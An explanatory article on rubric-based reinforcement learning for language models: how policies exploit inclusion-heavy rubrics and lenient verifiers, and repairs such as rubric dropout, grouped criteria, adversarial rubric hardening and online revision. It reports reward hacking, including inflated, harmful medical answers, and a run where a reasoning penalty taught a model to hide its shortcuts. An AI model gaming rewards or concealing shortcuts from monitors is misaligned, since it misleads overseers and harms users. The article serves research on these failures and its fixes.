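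Some verifiers hardly seem to check for the required content. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used a language model to delete everything the criterion asked for, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 percent. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived. The answer only mentioned that medical guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marked the criterion as met.

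### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Even a perfect verifier can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. To separate verifier errors from gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

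The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. After training, the average ratings had changed as follows:

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The answers had become much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics rewarded this behavior. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 percent was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. If those rates apply equally to heavy and light criteria, the increase added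 about 13 points to the total score and the decrease subtracted only 0.2.

This is a form of the coverage difficulty that rubric writers will find hard to avoid. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but an answer can be misleading, rambling or overconfident in far too many ways to list. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better than RubricHub's language models, but they still gave 76.1 percent of the weight to including things. This may be why the model's HealthBench score kept rising in a run where judges without a rubric rated its answers as worse than before.

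The judges were language models, and they may penalize long answers more than patients would. They had agreed reasonably well with human experts when applying single criteria, but choosing the better of two whole answers is a different task. The researchers also trained each version only once, and their evidence linking the inclusion criteria to worse answers is correlational.

A second group found the same reversal with different models and repeated training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on RubricHub's medical questions. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But HealthBench also has a set of criteria that physicians agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether an answer gets the main decision right, and the model's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user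 wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long answer.

The effect depends on the task. The same kind of training lowered this sort of score less in science and dialogue than in medicine, and raised it by 16 points in creative and other writing. The researchers could not fully explain this increase.

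### Why an omitted feature gets worse

A reward that omits something people care about gives the policy no reason to protect it, and training can make it worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this happens when the features people care about compete for a limited resource.

Suppose only two features of a medical answer matter, completeness and clarity, and the answer's true value is their sum. Both take up the reader's limited attention, so improving one eventually means giving up some of the other:

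completeness² + clarity² ≤ 100

The reward counts only completeness. As training increases it, the answer might change like this:

| Completeness (the reward) | Clarity | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the reward and the true value rise together, because the answer was too short. Later, small gains in completeness come with large losses in clarity. Training continues because the policy can still increase its reward slightly by giving up more clarity. It stops only when clarity reaches its minimum, and by then the answer is worse than at the start.

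The proof uses the same reasoning. If an omitted feature is above its minimum, the policy can still raise its reward by trading some of that feature for one that the reward counts. Changing the weights on the rewarded features does not prevent this, as long as more of each still earns more.

This part of the theorem assumes that more of every feature is always better, that the features compete for the same resource, and that the policy settles at the highest reward it can reach. A second result is that the true value can fall below any level you choose. This also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted feature can fall very low. In the example, clarity cannot go below zero, so the damage is limited.

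Real training only partly meets these assumptions. Developers stop long before the reward reaches its maximum, and a model that is still learning can often become more complete and clearer at the same time. Reviewers also questioned how well the result applies to real systems, according to NeurIPS's summary of their comments on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). The theorem therefore explains well why quality can rise and then fall, but it cannot be used to predict when the fall will begin.

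Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. One is to stop the policy from changing anything that the reward omits, which is hard when nobody has a list of the omitted features. The other is for a person to check the results regularly and change the reward. In the example, a person who checked when completeness was 8 and clarity was 6 would see that raising clarity had become the easier way to improve the answer, and would start rewarding clarity. The reward never has to contain both features at once. But the policy must change slowly enough for the person to keep up, and it must not waste the resource that the features share.

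On this account, maintaining an incomplete reward is part of what makes it safe to use. A fixed rubric can become a bad reward even if medicine, the law and the verifier stay the same.

### Why adding penalties is not enough

Writing more penalties may not be enough to offset the 90.2 percent of the weight that is for including things. Removing the penalties from Gunjal and colleagues' machine-written rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that a useful penalty has to anticipate the mistakes a model will make, which may take human experience.

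A penalty can also teach a model to hide its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces to work through a problem before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

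Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working very well. Google gave the incident as an example of why it does not penalize its models' reasoning. The incident was a mistake in one training run and did not involve a rubric, but a rubric with penalties carries a similar risk. If a verifier can detect a false claim only when the answer states it plainly, a penalty for false claims may lead to vaguer answers instead of more accurate ones.

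### Repairs that keep the same criteria

The easiest repair is to stop training before the answers get worse. This requires a measure other than the training reward, which was highest at or near the end of the runs with GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues found a measure that needs no panel or verifier. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to a question, and calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

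The method adds no work for the people who write rubrics. But it cannot detect a missing criterion, because it only compares the model's output with what the model would write if shown the same incomplete rubric.

Another repair is to remove criteria at random. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed about 30 or 50 percent of each rubric, with a new selection at every training step. They graded all the answers to a question at that step on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable. The idea is that a trick that satisfies only one criterion will earn credit less reliably than a generally better answer.

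A stronger model that had not taken part in training graded the results. Late in training, omitting criteria raised the scores it gave by up to 3 points on difficult HealthBench questions and by up to 7 points on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Scores still declined, but more slowly. In the best science case, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

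The peaks were similar, at 31.5 with half the medical criteria omitted and 31.2 with all of them included, so a developer who could identify the peak and stop there would gain little from omitting criteria. The method is most useful when developers can't afford to check for the peak with the stronger model, which cost 20 times as much as the verifier.

Near-duplicates weaken the method. If each of the three criteria about gravity in RubricHub's ankle surgery rubric has a 50 percent chance of being left out, the chance that all three disappear at once is

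0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or one in eight. Leaving them out as a group raises this to one in two. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried grouping similar criteria in this way, and it improved the results further for every size of model they tested.

Randomly omitting criteria slightly reduces the need for upkeep, because a flawed rubric does less harm and nobody has to write anything new. Omitting 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than omitting none. Another method, which automatically gave more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers, also did worse than the unchanged rubric, perhaps because it gave the most weight to the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

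### Criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts much of the blame on addition. In a weighted sum, a model can miss the most important point and make up the loss with easier ones. Consider an invented rubric for the baby with a fever:

| Group | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Asks how old the baby is | 5 |
| Urgency | Says when to go to the hospital | 6 |
| Home care | Recommends fluids | 3 |
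| Home care | Recommends light clothing | 3 |
| Home care | Says to take the temperature again later | 3 |

One answer covers everything except when to go to the hospital and scores 14/20, or 0.70. Another deals with urgency properly but omits home care and scores 11/20, or 0.55, so adding up the points ranks the more dangerous answer higher.

Now suppose a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The first answer loses all the points for urgency and scores 9/20, or 0.45. The second still scores 0.55 and wins.

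The repair also adds a failure clause to each group, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels that group's points whatever else the answer includes. Before training anything, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the rewards changed:

| Edit to the answer | Change with a weighted sum | Change with groups and failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
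| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved either reward by about 1 point. Compared with that, deleting the most important advice barely lowered the weighted-sum reward. Anyone can run this test on a rubric before paying for training.

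Training with the groups raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, which is well below the untrained model's 54.1. It did not lower the score on the question-specific rubrics. Points still add up across groups, so the model gained by writing more, and its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

The requirement to meet every criterion probably did not cause the improvement. Giving partial credit within each group led to a score of 36.3, and having the verifier give the whole rubric one overall score led to 36.7. The second result agrees with Gunjal and colleagues, whose best method also used a single overall score. In these versions, no criterion earns a fixed number of points by itself. Shortening the answers without regrouping the criteria raised the score only to 27.1, so length was not the main cause.

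On these medical questions, training the model to imitate RubricHub's sample answers worked better than using the rubrics as a reward. The model trained by imitation scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, higher than the untrained model. But imitation lowered performance elsewhere, including a 12-point drop on GPQA-Diamond for the larger model.

Grouping requires little upkeep at first, because a language model does it once before training. Later changes may take more care, because grouping reduces one kind of reward hacking by deliberately making the criteria interact. A badly worded new criterion worth 3 points can lower an answer's score by at most about 3 points in a weighted sum, but in a group where every criterion must be met, it can cancel the credit for all the others.

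### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works from wrong answers, as the pathologists who wrote ripple-down rules did, but generates them in advance.

One language model writes a bad answer meant to get full marks. The verifier checks that it does, and a separate model confirms that the answer has a serious flaw. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

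In one example, a user asks about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which the better one was already known. Rubrics written directly by a language model gave the better answer the higher score 70.1 percent of the time. The strongest rival method reached 74.0 percent and the repaired rubrics 77.1 percent. The repair hardly changed the number of criteria, so it mostly improved their content.

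It was essential that the model write an actual bad answer. Accuracy was 71.7 percent when the model only described possible flaws in the rubric, and 72.8 percent when it wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric but did not try to make it bad. This is good evidence for the knowledge engineers' habit of showing experts specific mistakes instead of asking them whether a list is complete, although here language models acted as both engineer and expert.

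Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin. On one test that corrects for answer length, the strongest of the three models had a win rate of 42.4 percent, compared with 42.2 percent when trained on the best rival rubrics and 40.0 percent before training. The researchers did not track whether the models went on to exploit the new rubrics, so the evidence that the repair prevents reward hacking is indirect.

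This repair moves work from maintaining rubrics to preparing them. Each rubric needs many calls to language models, but people don't have to write anything. If the attacks find the gaps that training would have found, there will be less to correct later. The attacks may miss those gaps, because the attacker is a different model from the policy and makes a few attempts per rubric, whereas training makes thousands.

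### Changing the rubric during training

The remaining repairs change the rubric during training, after the policy's answers reveal gaps in it. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues draw new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers. *DR Tulu*, which trains models to research a question and write a report, also updates its rubrics alongside the policy. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the argument for both is that rubrics written beforehand miss failures that appear only as the policy changes. Updating rubrics during training is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, based on their theory.

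Fan and Yoon tested a more cautious version, which changes the wording and weights of the criteria between stages of training. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. It accepts a new wording only if the criterion keeps its original meaning and the verifier agrees better with a separate set of reference judgments. It also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that keep minor criteria from outweighing essential ones.

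The verifier also gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer can't earn much credit for content that the verifier has marked as missing. For example, an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 would earn 0.1.

The method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test about medical research, by 6 to 20 points compared with training on a fixed rubric and an ordinary verifier. On difficult HealthBench questions, the gain was about 3 points. These gains are among the largest from any of the repairs, but the method also added a second reward based on factual questions and paired each prompt with a version that changed one fact. It is therefore unclear how much of the overall gain came from revising the rubric.

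Repairs of this kind add the most upkeep, because a person or model must keep inspecting answers and editing criteria throughout training. Language models can do this much faster than XCON's maintainers could, so the extra work may be acceptable. Controlling the result is harder. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that a rubric and policy that change together can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift away from their original purpose.

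Fan and Yoon guard against drift by keeping the original requirements fixed. This helps when a verifier misreads a criterion, but it prevents the method from adding a requirement that the first author forgot. Methods that write new criteria can add it, but they run a greater risk of including something that no expert would have asked for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person who changes the reward can see everything that matters and knows how much each part is worth. A language model that revises a rubric has to infer this from the answers it is given, so their theoretical guarantee does not apply.
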